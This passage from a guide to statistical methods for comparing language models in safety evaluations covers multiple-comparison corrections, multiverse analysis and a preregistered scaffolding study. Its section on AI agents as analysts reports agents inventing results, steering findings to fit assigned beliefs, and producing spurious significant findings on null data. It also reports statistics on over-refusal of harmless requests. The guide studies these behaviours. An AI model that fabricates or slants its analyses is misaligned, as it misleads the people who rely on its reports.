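Bonferroni and Holm stay valid under any dependence, but they can be stricter than necessary. If twelve tests were exact copies of one test, Bonferroni would still divide the significance threshold by twelve, even though no correction would be needed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) measured the effect of dependence by simulating four equally good models on 400 shared questions, 2,000 times. At least one of the six pairwise tests was falsely significant in 19.2% of the runs, compared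 with 26.5% for six independent tests. Bonferroni reduced this to 4.2%, close enough to 5% that a less strict procedure could have improved on it only slightly.

Benjamini-Hochberg needs more care when comparisons are dependent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency* that it stays valid under "positive regression dependency". Roughly, this means that when a comparison with no real difference gives a high test statistic, the other statistics are more likely to be high too. One of their examples is comparing many treatments with a single control, which resembles testing whether model A beats each of its rivals. The lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* add that the 2001 proof does not require continuous test statistics, so it can also apply to tests on small counts of harmful responses.

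Comparing every pair of models breaks the condition. A lucky batch of responses from B shrinks A's lead over B and widens B's lead over C, so these two leads are negatively correlated. Benjamini-Hochberg may still work well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. A team that wants a guarantee can use Benjamini-Yekutieli, which declares two differences significant in the example, instead of seven. For 315 comparisons, it divides Benjamini-Hochberg's thresholds by 6.3.

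Resampling methods measure the dependence instead of assuming the worst. The bootstrap version of max-T has four steps:

1. Compute a test statistic for each comparison.
2. Draw the prompts again at random, with repeats allowed, keeping all the models' results on a prompt together. Subtract the observed differences so that no real difference remains.
3. Record the largest statistic among all the comparisons, and repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
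4. Declare a comparison real if its original statistic exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

Romano-Wolf, a refinement, then sets aside the comparisons that passed and repeats the process on the rest, as Holm does.

Max-T usually gains little over Bonferroni when the comparisons are between different models. If six equally precise models are compared in all 15 pairs, a difference must exceed 2.85 standard errors under max-T and 2.94 under Bonferroni. If one model is compared with each of the other five, the thresholds are 2.51 and 2.58. Max-T helps more when the tests nearly duplicate each other, as when a team scores the same responses with 12 wordings of one judge's prompt.

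Arawjo tested eleven strategies on simulated evaluations with 3 to 20 models or prompts. On pass-or-fail data, Bonferroni separated the best option from all the others in 21.0% of simulations, Holm in 21.9%, and both Romano-Wolf and Shaffer's procedure in 22.8%. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm by excluding logically impossible combinations of equal pairs. If two of six models really differ, no other model can equal both, so at most 10 of the 15 pairs can still be equal. The second-smallest p-value is therefore compared with 0.05/10 instead of Holm's 0.05/14.

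Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf when there are at least 30 items and every group has at least five observations of its rarer outcome, and Shaffer's procedure otherwise. Safety grids often have groups with fewer than five. Model A's cybercrime cell has only four harmful responses, so the team should use Shaffer's procedure despite having 50 prompts. It would lose little, because in simulations based on real pass-or-fail benchmark results, Shaffer's procedure found the best option slightly more often than Romano-Wolf (15.1% compared with 14.3%). For simultaneous confidence intervals on several differences, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which tests each of m comparisons at a significance level of 1 − 0.95^(1/m). With 15 pairs, this gives 99.66% intervals.

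Correction also changes results on real data. Mandujano Reyes compared six models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level before correction, and three remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three failed under another defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. A ranking claim that depends on such a small margin is too fragile to be a headline result, even if it passes the threshold.

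### Searches that invent their own hypotheses

Counting the tests becomes harder when a program decides what to test. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies searches in which a language model queries another model and proposes patterns in its behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English or drawing cats of one colour too often. The team checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Searches that relied on the language model's judgement had false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%.

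Their first remedy uses half of the search's queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs. The search then converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the pattern is not real. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that there is no pattern. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large sum is evidence against it. The search can multiply e-values from successive batches of queries, which lets it return to a promising pattern and collect more evidence.

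The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg sorts K patterns by their e-values and declares the top k, where k is the largest number for which

k × (k-th largest e-value)/K ≥ 1/(target false discovery rate).

It holds under any dependence between the tests, which suits a search whose hypotheses overlap in unknown ways. With a target of 10%, it greatly reduced false discovery rates, though the rates for some tasks still exceeded the target. Madras and colleagues suspect that some proposed patterns were too poorly specified to test.

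This procedure made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. For a fixed list of tests, the loss can be larger. With the team's conversion, e = κp^(κ−1) for a constant κ between 0 and 1, the basic version would not declare any of the twelve differences above a discovery, for any κ. The team's second method, DISCO, recovered some of the lost discoveries by adjusting to the number of patterns actually tested, instead of requiring an upper limit in advance. An automated search for new failures needs a method like these, but an evaluation with a registered list of comparisons does not.

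### Pulling noisy cells towards the average

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) reject the aim of these corrections, which is to guard against false claims of a difference. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, they argue that real effects are almost never exactly equal, so the more serious errors are getting the direction of a difference wrong and greatly overstating its size. They propose a multilevel model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each noisy estimate towards the average.

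For the gap between two models in one harm category, the adjusted estimate is

(y/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²),

where y is the observed gap, s its standard error, μ the average gap over all categories, and τ the standard deviation of the true gaps between categories. In the 126-cell grid, the cybercrime gap between A and B was 18 points, with a standard error of 7.3. Suppose the average gap is 2 points and τ is 5. The adjusted gap is about 7 points, with an interval from −1 to 15. An ordinary correction would leave the estimate at 18 points and widen the interval around it. The multilevel estimate is more useful to someone deciding between A and B, because the most striking cell in a grid usually overstates the true gap.

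Gelman and colleagues tested a multilevel model on simulated data based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects varied little compared with the noise. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of their significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one significant difference in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. When real differences are large, the model barely adjusts the estimates. In a comparison of US states' average mathematics scores, it supported more claims than ordinary tests with a false discovery rate correction.

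The test was favourable because the simulated effects came from a normal distribution, as the statistical model assumed. But a safety grid may contain one category that is unlike the others. If an update makes an AI model much worse on chemical weapons and leaves the other six categories unchanged, the statistical model will pull the estimate of the one real failure towards an average of no change. The result also depends heavily on τ, which can't be estimated precisely from seven categories. In the cybercrime example, τ = 2 would give an adjusted gap of 3 points and τ = 15 would give 15. A team should therefore analyse its most dangerous categories separately.

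A multilevel model does not by itself remove the need for correction. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, made no adjustment because its models included random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. Such random effects pull together the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but not the differences between groups, unless the model also gives those differences a common distribution. The mixed model that Mandujano Reyes recommends likewise estimates each language model's score without pulling it towards the others, so Mandujano Reyes still corrects the comparisons.

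### Alarms and claims of superiority

In *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman objected to correction for a different reason. He argued that it reduces false positives only by increasing the number of real effects that researchers miss, and that researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. In a safety evaluation, the missed effect may be that a new version of a model has started helping with weapons.

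Correcting for many comparisons can make a real increase in harmful responses easy to miss. In a hypothetical example, a developer compares an updated model with the old one in 21 cells (seven categories under three methods), with 100 prompts per cell. In one cell, the true harmful-response rate has risen from 5% to 15%. With a one-sided test, which looks only for increases, and a Bonferroni correction for 21 tests, the developer has about a 33% chance of detecting the increase.

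A better design uses two stages. The developer first flags any cell where the increase has a p-value below 0.10, which detects the real problem 87% of the time but also produces about two false alarms. The developer then retests the roughly three flagged cells, giving both versions 300 new prompts in each and correcting for three tests. If the first stage flagged the real problem, the retest confirms it 98% of the time, so the overall detection rate is about 85%. The retest adds 1,800 responses to the original 4,200. If the developer instead spread those 1,800 over all the cells and tested once with Bonferroni, they would detect the problem only about half the time.

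The lenient threshold is acceptable because a retest of a few hundred responses is enough to rule out a false alarm. If the flagged category is dangerous enough, the developer should hold the release until the retest is finished. Finding no alarms does not show that the update is safe. Showing that would require an equivalence test.

A claim that model A is safer than its rivals should meet a strict threshold, because buyers will act on it, the company that makes A has a reason to promote it, and often nobody will retest it. Holm's or Shaffer's procedure, applied to the registered comparisons, suits such a claim. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for choosing which of many findings to follow up, where a few errors are tolerable.

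The direction of the tests also matters. Mytsyk and colleagues tested only for improvement. One of their training runs increased sycophancy by 24 percentage points under the ordinary prompt, but because of this choice, none of the 166 tests could have marked the increase as significant. A safety team that tests whether a new safeguard helps should also test whether it does harm.

### P-values that are wrong before correction

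These procedures all assume that each p-value is valid on its own, so they can't correct for forking paths. With five tests, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.01. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect and four choices left open, and 21.5% of them met that threshold. If five independent tests all had this much flexibility, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.785⁵, or 70%, instead of the intended 5%.

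The method that produces the p-values or intervals can fail too. Arawjo compared eight prompts on 20 test items, using bootstrap intervals widened with the Šidák correction for the 28 pairs. In about 90% of repetitions, at least one interval still missed the true difference.

A significant result can also be real but easy to misinterpret. The training run that increased sycophancy under the ordinary prompt appeared to reduce it by 24 points under a second prompt, and this result survived the correction. But the model had collapsed into giving the same answer to nearly every question, so it no longer changed its answers to suit the user. Mytsyk and colleagues caught this because accuracy had fallen to about 50% on true-or-false questions.

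Judge bias produces the most convincing errors because more data makes them more statistically significant. In the earlier example, a judge reported harmful-response rates of 22% and 30% for two models whose true rates were both 20%. With 1,000 prompts per model, this false gap would have a p-value of about 0.00004, small enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 315 comparisons.

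Arawjo gives a real example with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models graded the essays, and their average score agreed with human raters well enough to meet a common standard for "substantial agreement". The average score differed significantly between topics in three of the six pairs after Holm's correction, with a p-value of 0.0003 for one pair, but the human raters' scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Using 30 human labels per topic to correct the models' average score raised the p-value of the overall test for a difference among topics from 0.0002 to 0.31, and none of the six pairs remained significant.

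## Running the alternative analyses

A registered plan stops a team from choosing its analysis to suit the results, but the results still depend on what the team registered. In the plan for the 126-cell grid, the team chose one judge and counted partial answers as harmful. An equally careful team could have chosen another judge and counted only full answers as harmful. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that preregistration fixes one combination of choices, so readers still can't see whether the others would have led to the same conclusion. They propose a multiverse analysis, which reports the results of every reasonable combination.

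### From a list of choices to a curve

Steegen and colleagues ran the alternative analyses on data from Durante's team. The team's first study, of 275 women, had found that religiosity varied with fertility in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues listed five choices in preparing the data, and took the alternatives from the team's other publications where they could. They used five definitions of the fertile days, two ways of dating the next period, three ways of deciding who was single, three rules for irregular cycles and two for women unsure of their dates, giving 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent, for example because they used a woman's reported cycle length to exclude her but her computed cycle length to date her next period. Of the remaining 120, only seven gave p < 0.05.

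The second study, of 502 women, held up better, with 88 of 210 combinations significant. A grid of the p-values showed that much depended on whether a researcher counted women who had answered "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, counted them as attached or left them out. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the first study's 120 combinations to 40. Steegen and colleagues call this "deflating" the multiverse. A safety team can do it by stating in its definition of harm whether partial instructions count.

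Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method in *Specification Curve*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2020. They include a specification if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. They plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with the choices that produced each one marked below it, so readers can see which choices tend to produce the lowest and highest estimates.

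One of their examples was the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of four published critiques, two objected to including storms with extremely high death tolls and two to how the original analysis adjusted for the cost of the damage. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 gave an effect in the claimed direction, but only 37 were significant. Changing almost any arbitrary decision in the original analysis made its effect non-significant, so readers could judge the finding fragile without deciding which critic was right.

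### Ninety-six versions of one claim

Suppose a safety team wants to know how much its choices affect the claim that model A has a lower harmful-response rate than model B under the jailbreak. It lists five choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Judge | Three judge models |
| Judge wording | Four sets of instructions |
| Ambiguous labels (partial answers) | Count as safe, or as harmful |
| Average | Over all prompts, or over the seven category rates |
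| Exclusions | Keep every prompt, or drop prompts where either response was empty or cut off |

These make 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 specifications, including the registered analysis. The team then removes unreasonable options, such as a wording about whether a response is offensive instead of whether it helps someone do harm.

Duplicates are harder to spot. Every category has 50 prompts, so the two averages are identical unless the team drops some prompts. As a result, 24 of the 96 specifications exactly duplicate another 24. Suppose the team overlooks this and runs all 96. The table shows how many favour A and the range of the gap (B's rate minus A's) in percentage points.

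| Judge | Full answers only | Full and partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 16 of 16 (4 to 8) | 16 of 16 (1 to 3) |
| Judge 2 | 16 of 16 (3 to 7) | 16 of 16 (1 to 3) |
| Judge 3 | 16 of 16 (2 to 5) | 0 of 16 (−3 to −1) |

Model A is safer in 80 of 96 specifications. To find which choices matter, the team compares the options of each choice in turn. A is safer in 20 of the 24 specifications for each wording, and in 40 of the 48 for each average and each exclusion rule, so none of those choices affects the direction. With judge 3, A is safer in only 16 of 32. The table shows that A is safer in all of judge 3's specifications that count only full answers, and B is safer in all of those that also count partial answers. Comparing the judges alone would not reveal this pattern.

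In a useful summary, the team would therefore report that A had the lower rate except when they used judge 3 and counted partial answers as harmful. They would also report how many of the differences were significant, for example that 24 were, all favouring A and all from analyses that counted only full answers as harmful. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes reading a multiverse for its estimates from reading it for its specifications, and argues that current plots support the second poorly. For a set this small, a table of the two or three choices that affect the result is often clearer than a plot with 96 columns.

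### Why 80 of 96 is not a probability

The 83% is the share of specifications that favor A, not the probability that A is safer. All 96 specifications use the same responses, so if model A's responses happened to be unusually safe, its score would improve in nearly all of them. The share also depends on which specifications the team listed. Adding eight wordings for judge 1 that gave the same results as the first four would raise it to 144 of 160, or 90%. Removing judge 3 would raise it to 64 of 64.

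Even when every specification agrees on the direction of an effect, that agreement can be weak evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment in which researchers had sent employers fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names. All 90 specifications showed fewer callbacks for Black names. But when they shuffled the names at random, so that no real effect remained, all 90 specifications agreed on a direction in a quarter of the shuffled datasets. Counting ties as half, this gives a p-value of 0.125. The size of the effect was much stronger evidence. The median estimate was 3.1 percentage points fewer callbacks, with p < 0.002.

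A similar permutation test works for two models that answered the same prompts:

1. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two models' responses, together with every label that the judges gave them.
2. Recompute all 96 gaps and record one summary of them, such as the median.
3. Repeat both steps 5,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a summary at least as extreme as the real one, in either direction.

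The swaps remove any real difference between the models but preserve the similarity between specifications. If some prompts are rewordings of the same request, the team should swap them as a group. When the comparison doesn't allow swapping, Simonsohn and colleagues use a bootstrap instead.

The test needs a single summary, chosen in advance, because different summaries can give different results. A second claim in the CV study was that better qualifications helped applicants with Black names less than those with White names. Testing this claim with the median effect gave p = 0.03, but testing it with the number of significant specifications gave p = 0.16. If the median gap between models A and B were 2.7 points with p = 0.16, the 96 specifications together would not rule out chance.

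The permutation test can't distinguish a bias shared by all three judges from a real difference between the models. A significant curve also doesn't show which specifications are significant on their own. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a later method that tests individual specifications as well as the whole set, while controlling for multiple comparisons.

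### Rescoring responses and generating new ones

All 96 specifications use the same 700 stored responses, 350 from each model. Three judges, each using four wordings, must label every response a total of 12 times. That takes 8,400 judgments, and everything else is arithmetic. Adding a second temperature would double the set to 192 specifications and require 700 new responses and another 8,400 judgments. Changing the provider, the system prompt or the wording of the jailbreak would require as many new responses and judgments.

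A team with a limited budget can run every combination of the scoring choices and change the generation settings one at a time. This would miss a generation setting that matters only in combination with another. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of specifications when the full set is too large, which gives some chance of catching such combinations. The team should also repeat the registered settings at least once, because two runs with identical settings can differ by chance.

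Machine-learning researchers have applied multiverse analysis to both training and evaluation. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) found that claims about which optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) is best depended heavily on the learning rate. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) apply the method to fairness and warn of "fairness hacking", in which a developer makes an unfair model look fair by choosing how to evaluate it.

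In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks related to alignment, including XSTest, which measures excessive refusal. They varied the prompt template, the sampling settings and the number of worked examples in the prompt together with the scoring method, which either extracted the answer from the model's text or compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers. This produced 612 results, each for one model on one benchmark under one configuration.

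For every pair of models, they counted the configurations that went against the majority verdict. The table gives the highest share for any pair.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Text answers only | Probabilities only | Orders of the three models seen (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 5 |
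| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | Not available | 25.0% | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, part of the disagreement came from mixing two measurements, probabilities and text answers. All 12 configurations that used probabilities ranked the three models in the same order. On ToxiGen and XSTest, text answers alone produced at least as much disagreement, so mixing was not the cause. XSTest produced all six possible orders, one of them only at the highest temperature.

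These shares exaggerate how often a clear verdict would reverse. Each is the figure for the worst of three pairs, and a reversal of a fraction of a point counts as much as one of ten points. With about 295 questions per benchmark, some of the pairs may have been practically tied. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to these small, compressed models and did not test jailbreaks.

They also ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular evaluation packages, lm-evaluation-harness, HELM-lite and Inspect AI, with nominally identical settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, for example, one compares the probabilities of complete answers and another those of the letters A to D. Each package also used its own sample of 300 questions, but that alone would rarely produce a gap of even ten points. Scores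 from different packages are therefore not comparable, even if the reports name the same benchmark and model.

### Giving many analysts the same data

A team can run only the alternatives it thinks of. Projects that give one dataset to many independent analysts show how much a single team might miss.

In the best-known example, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence that they were and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams used the same procedure, and on average about a fifth of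 the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis.

Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams disagreed even on the direction of the effect. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative, about a sixth were significantly positive, and the rest were compatible with no effect.

Safety evaluators should have less room to disagree than the immigration teams did. Those teams had to decide how to measure immigration, which countries to include and what to adjust for, whereas models A and B answered identical prompts, so comparing them needs little adjustment. But evaluators can still disagree considerably about which judge, harm definition and prompt set to use.

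### AI agents as the analysts

Projects of this kind take a lot of work when humans do the analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that one in finance, with 164 teams, took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work. In 2026, several research groups used AI agents instead of human analysts.

Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the football data. An AI auditor rejected a third of them, some for invented results. The rest differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis. Telling the agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But agents strongly encouraged to search for supporting analyses reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told the hypothesis was implausible. The auditor rejected many of the aggressive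 analyses, which narrowed this gap but did not close it.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) shows that a stated belief was enough to shift AI agents' results. Each agent tried 100 specifications over ten rounds and reported one. On the immigration data, the average estimates of agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with those views. A gap of 0.008 remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link. Across four datasets, 137 of 160 reports passed an AI review for major errors, so the final report alone would seldom have revealed the problem. These agents saw each round's results before choosing the next analyses, which may be why their beliefs mattered more than in the study by Bertran and colleagues.

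Miao and colleagues then collected 4,392 of the agents' specifications that had passed review. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. Miao and colleagues propose an m-value, the probability that a randomly drawn analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. This turns a share of specifications into a probability, but only for a stated way of drawing them. Here they came from agents with three kinds of persona, and different personas could give a different m-value.

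The m-value was below 0.05 in 13.5% of the human analyses, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting. Another possible reason is that about a fifth of the human specifications used methods the agents didn't try.

The agents disagree in similar ways to humans, but sometimes use a narrower range of approaches. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data and six hypotheses from the finance project. On trading volume, the choice between measuring in dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation. Agents that used dollars typically found volume rising by 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found it falling by 4.6%. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, which the wording of the instructions may have encouraged, while 58% of the human teams had used a different approach based on relative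 changes. The choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, every Opus agent used one statistic, and 87% of Sonnet agents used another. Agents from one model family are therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of analysts.

Discussion also did not produce a justified consensus. Written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread. Agents using the same measure agreed much more closely after seeing the five top-rated reports, but mainly because they copied them.

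Agents also readily find effects that don't exist. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents returned a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected for multiple comparisons, but they had chosen the family of tests after looking at the data, so the p-values were still invalid.

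An agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the results, so Gunsilius and colleagues rerun it on subsamples of the data and measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable. In simulations, adjusting the p-value for this tendency brought the false positive rate close to 5%. The method assumes that nobody revised the agent's instructions in response to the results. A safety team that has registered its analysis can more simply have the agent run the registered script and use other agents only to suggest alternatives for the multiverse.

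### Deciding which specifications belong together

Adding specifications does not always make a multiverse analysis more informative. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that researchers often treat options as interchangeable when some are clearly better than others. If an analysis has five two-way choices and only one option in each is justified, then only one of the 32 combinations (3%) is justified throughout, and the results of the other 31 can obscure its result.

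They demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of adjustments and four rules for outliers into 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% were significant. A reader would have concluded that the effect was fragile or absent.

Much of the bias in the simulation came from adjusting for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause. Comparing only people who are equally tired distorts the relationship between the two causes, and these specifications tended to give negative estimates. Using a single blood marker also pulled estimates towards zero, because one marker measured inflammation less accurately than a combination of several. After Del Giudice and Gangestad removed the options they could not justify, two separate sets of six specifications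 remained, one for each plausible theory about the role of fatigue.

The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Suppose model A is safer because it refuses in one sentence where model B writes a long, partly helpful answer. Adjusting for response length would remove much of the real difference, because refusing makes the response shorter. If half the specifications in a multiverse analysis included this adjustment, the finding would look fragile.

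Supporters of the method accept much of this criticism. Steegen and colleagues say variation is uninformative when one option is clearly the most appropriate. They still want the set to include all plausible options, and consider it more misleading to report a single arbitrary analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude invalid specifications and say choosing the set requires expertise, so different experts will choose different sets. The curves then show whether two experts disagree about which analyses are valid or have reported different results from the same set.

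That leaves room for a team to choose the set that suits it. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that researchers must justify each decision with evidence or theory, which others can check. In Gao and Xiao's system for reanalysing published papers, one agent lists the options and another rates them before anyone has seen an estimate. Across ten papers, the second agent rated 952 of 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Li and colleagues instead admitted only settings with a documented source in benchmarks, evaluation packages or related research. That prevents a team from inventing convenient options, but a setting can be bad even if it is common.

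Del Giudice and Gangestad sort choices by whether the options are equivalent, not equivalent or uncertain. For a safety evaluation, this leads to a rule that a team can apply before it compares the models:

- If two options answer different questions, put them in separate sets.
- If evidence shows that one option measures the same thing worse, drop it and publish the reason.
- If two options must give the same number, keep one.
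- If the options measure the same thing about equally well, combine them in one set.
- If nobody can tell which option is better, report the results for each separately and label the comparison exploratory.

The rule first splits the 96 specifications into two groups. Those that count only full answers measure how often a model gives complete help, while those that also count partial answers measure how often it gives any help. Removing the duplicates leaves 36 specifications in each group. Model A is safer in all 36 that count only full answers and in 24 of the 36 that also count partial answers.

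All 12 reversals come from judge 3. Dropping it merely because it disagreed would be another forking path, so the team checks the judges against the human-labelled responses, using a minimum accuracy it registered in advance. If judge 3 falls below that minimum for either model, the team drops it from both sets, and the remaining 24 specifications in each set all favour A. If judge 3 is as accurate as the others, the team keeps it and must report that the direction of the result depends on the judge when partial answers count.

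In both cases, the registered claim remains unproven. Partial answers count as harmful under that claim, and no specification that counted them that way showed a significant difference. The finding on full answers held under every judge, wording, average and exclusion rule, but all of those analyses used the same 700 responses. The team should register this finding as a new claim and test it on new prompts before relying on it.

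## A preregistered safety study from plan to corrected results

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras combined most of the methods described so far: a registered plan, a correction for multiple comparisons, equivalence tests and specification curves. The version of 1 October 2026 corrects several results he published in February, so readers can see which findings held up after the corrections.

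### Six models, run four ways

Developers usually run safety benchmarks on a bare model, but many products put the model inside a scaffold. Gringras compared direct use with three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model call a tool, read the result and continue, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad.
- The multi-agent scaffold sends the model's answer to a critic, which is the same model with instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model can then revise its answer once.
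- Map-reduce has the model split a question into sub-questions, answers each one in a separate call to a "worker", and combines the answers in a final call.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Gringras gave them 2,617 prompts from four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What counts as safe |
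|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | The correct answer to a question about social groups, which is "unknown" when the passage doesn't settle it |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true answer, not a common misconception |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing 125 unsafe requests and answering 375 harmless ones |
| Sycophancy | 500 | The answer that the user does not favour |

This design produced 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy responses labelled as Gemini 3 Pro's that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gringras also dropped 625 empty responses, 66 GPT-5.2 responses whose stored prompt belonged to another question, and five that the judge model could not score. A program read the multiple-choice answers and counted unreadable ones as unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash scored responses to the refusal benchmark (XSTest and OR-Bench). The plan treated a scaffold as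 equivalent to direct use if it changed the safety rate by less than two percentage points.

### Predictions and deviations

Gringras registered four predictions about particular benchmarks and one about the overall trend.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The multi-agent scaffold reduces sycophancy | Confirmed: non-sycophantic answers rose by 2.1 points |
| Scaffolds produce more "unknown" answers on ambiguous BBQ questions | Not confirmed: the multi-agent scaffold did (96.8% to 98.6%), but ReAct did not |
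| The multi-agent scaffold refuses more harmless requests | Not confirmed: 30.9% to 32.0% (p = 0.10) |
| No scaffold changes TruthfulQA scores | Wrong: map-reduce lowered them from 83.5% to 64.2%, and the multi-agent scaffold raised them to 87.6% |
| Safety falls steadily as scaffolds get more complex | The trend test was significant, but nearly all the loss came with map-reduce |

The one confirmed benchmark prediction comes from the benchmark that Gringras registered last, a new set of sycophancy questions. The original "sycophancy" questions asked for facts about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention. This was noticed after Gringras had begun collecting data. An addendum to the plan added 500 new questions, and the old ones became a control with no safety content.

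Gringras published a log of nine deviations and marked four of them resolved, because the final analysis follows the plan on those four points. For example, an earlier version of the paper scored refusals with keyword rules instead of the registered judge.

Other deviations from the plan remain. A configuration error limited every call to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolded calls. Of the 625 empty responses, 519 had hit the limit. On the refusal benchmark, 42% of the Gemini responses with detailed records ended in a call of at least 1,000 tokens, so many may have stopped mid-answer. Gringras also replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler regression. The diagnostics from the original model are unavailable, so readers can't check whether the change was necessary. Gringras added Mistral Large 2 to the five registered models before unblinding the results,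 but the log doesn't include dates for the other changes.

### Small averages made of large effects

Under direct use, 75.9% of responses were safe. Map-reduce lowered this to 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 prompts.

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the rate by 0.8 points. Both differences were significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.017), and both scaffolds were equivalent to direct use within the two-point margin. These findings are compatible because a difference can be above zero and still be smaller than the margin. For the multi-agent scaffold, the 90% interval was a loss of 0.3 to 1.4 points, which excludes zero but lies well inside the margin. However, neither difference remains significant when Opus is excluded.

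ReAct had little opportunity to affect the result. It makes a second call to the model only if the model uses a tool, and only 24% of the ReAct responses with detailed records included a tool call. The rest were single calls with extra instructions, so the result is weak evidence about agents that use tools heavily.

The multi-agent average hides larger effects that cancel out. This table shows the change from direct use, in whole percentage points.

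| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |

Only four of these 12 differences passed the equivalence test. The pooled finding of equivalence therefore applies to this mix of prompts, and a team that cared mainly about BBQ could not rely on it.

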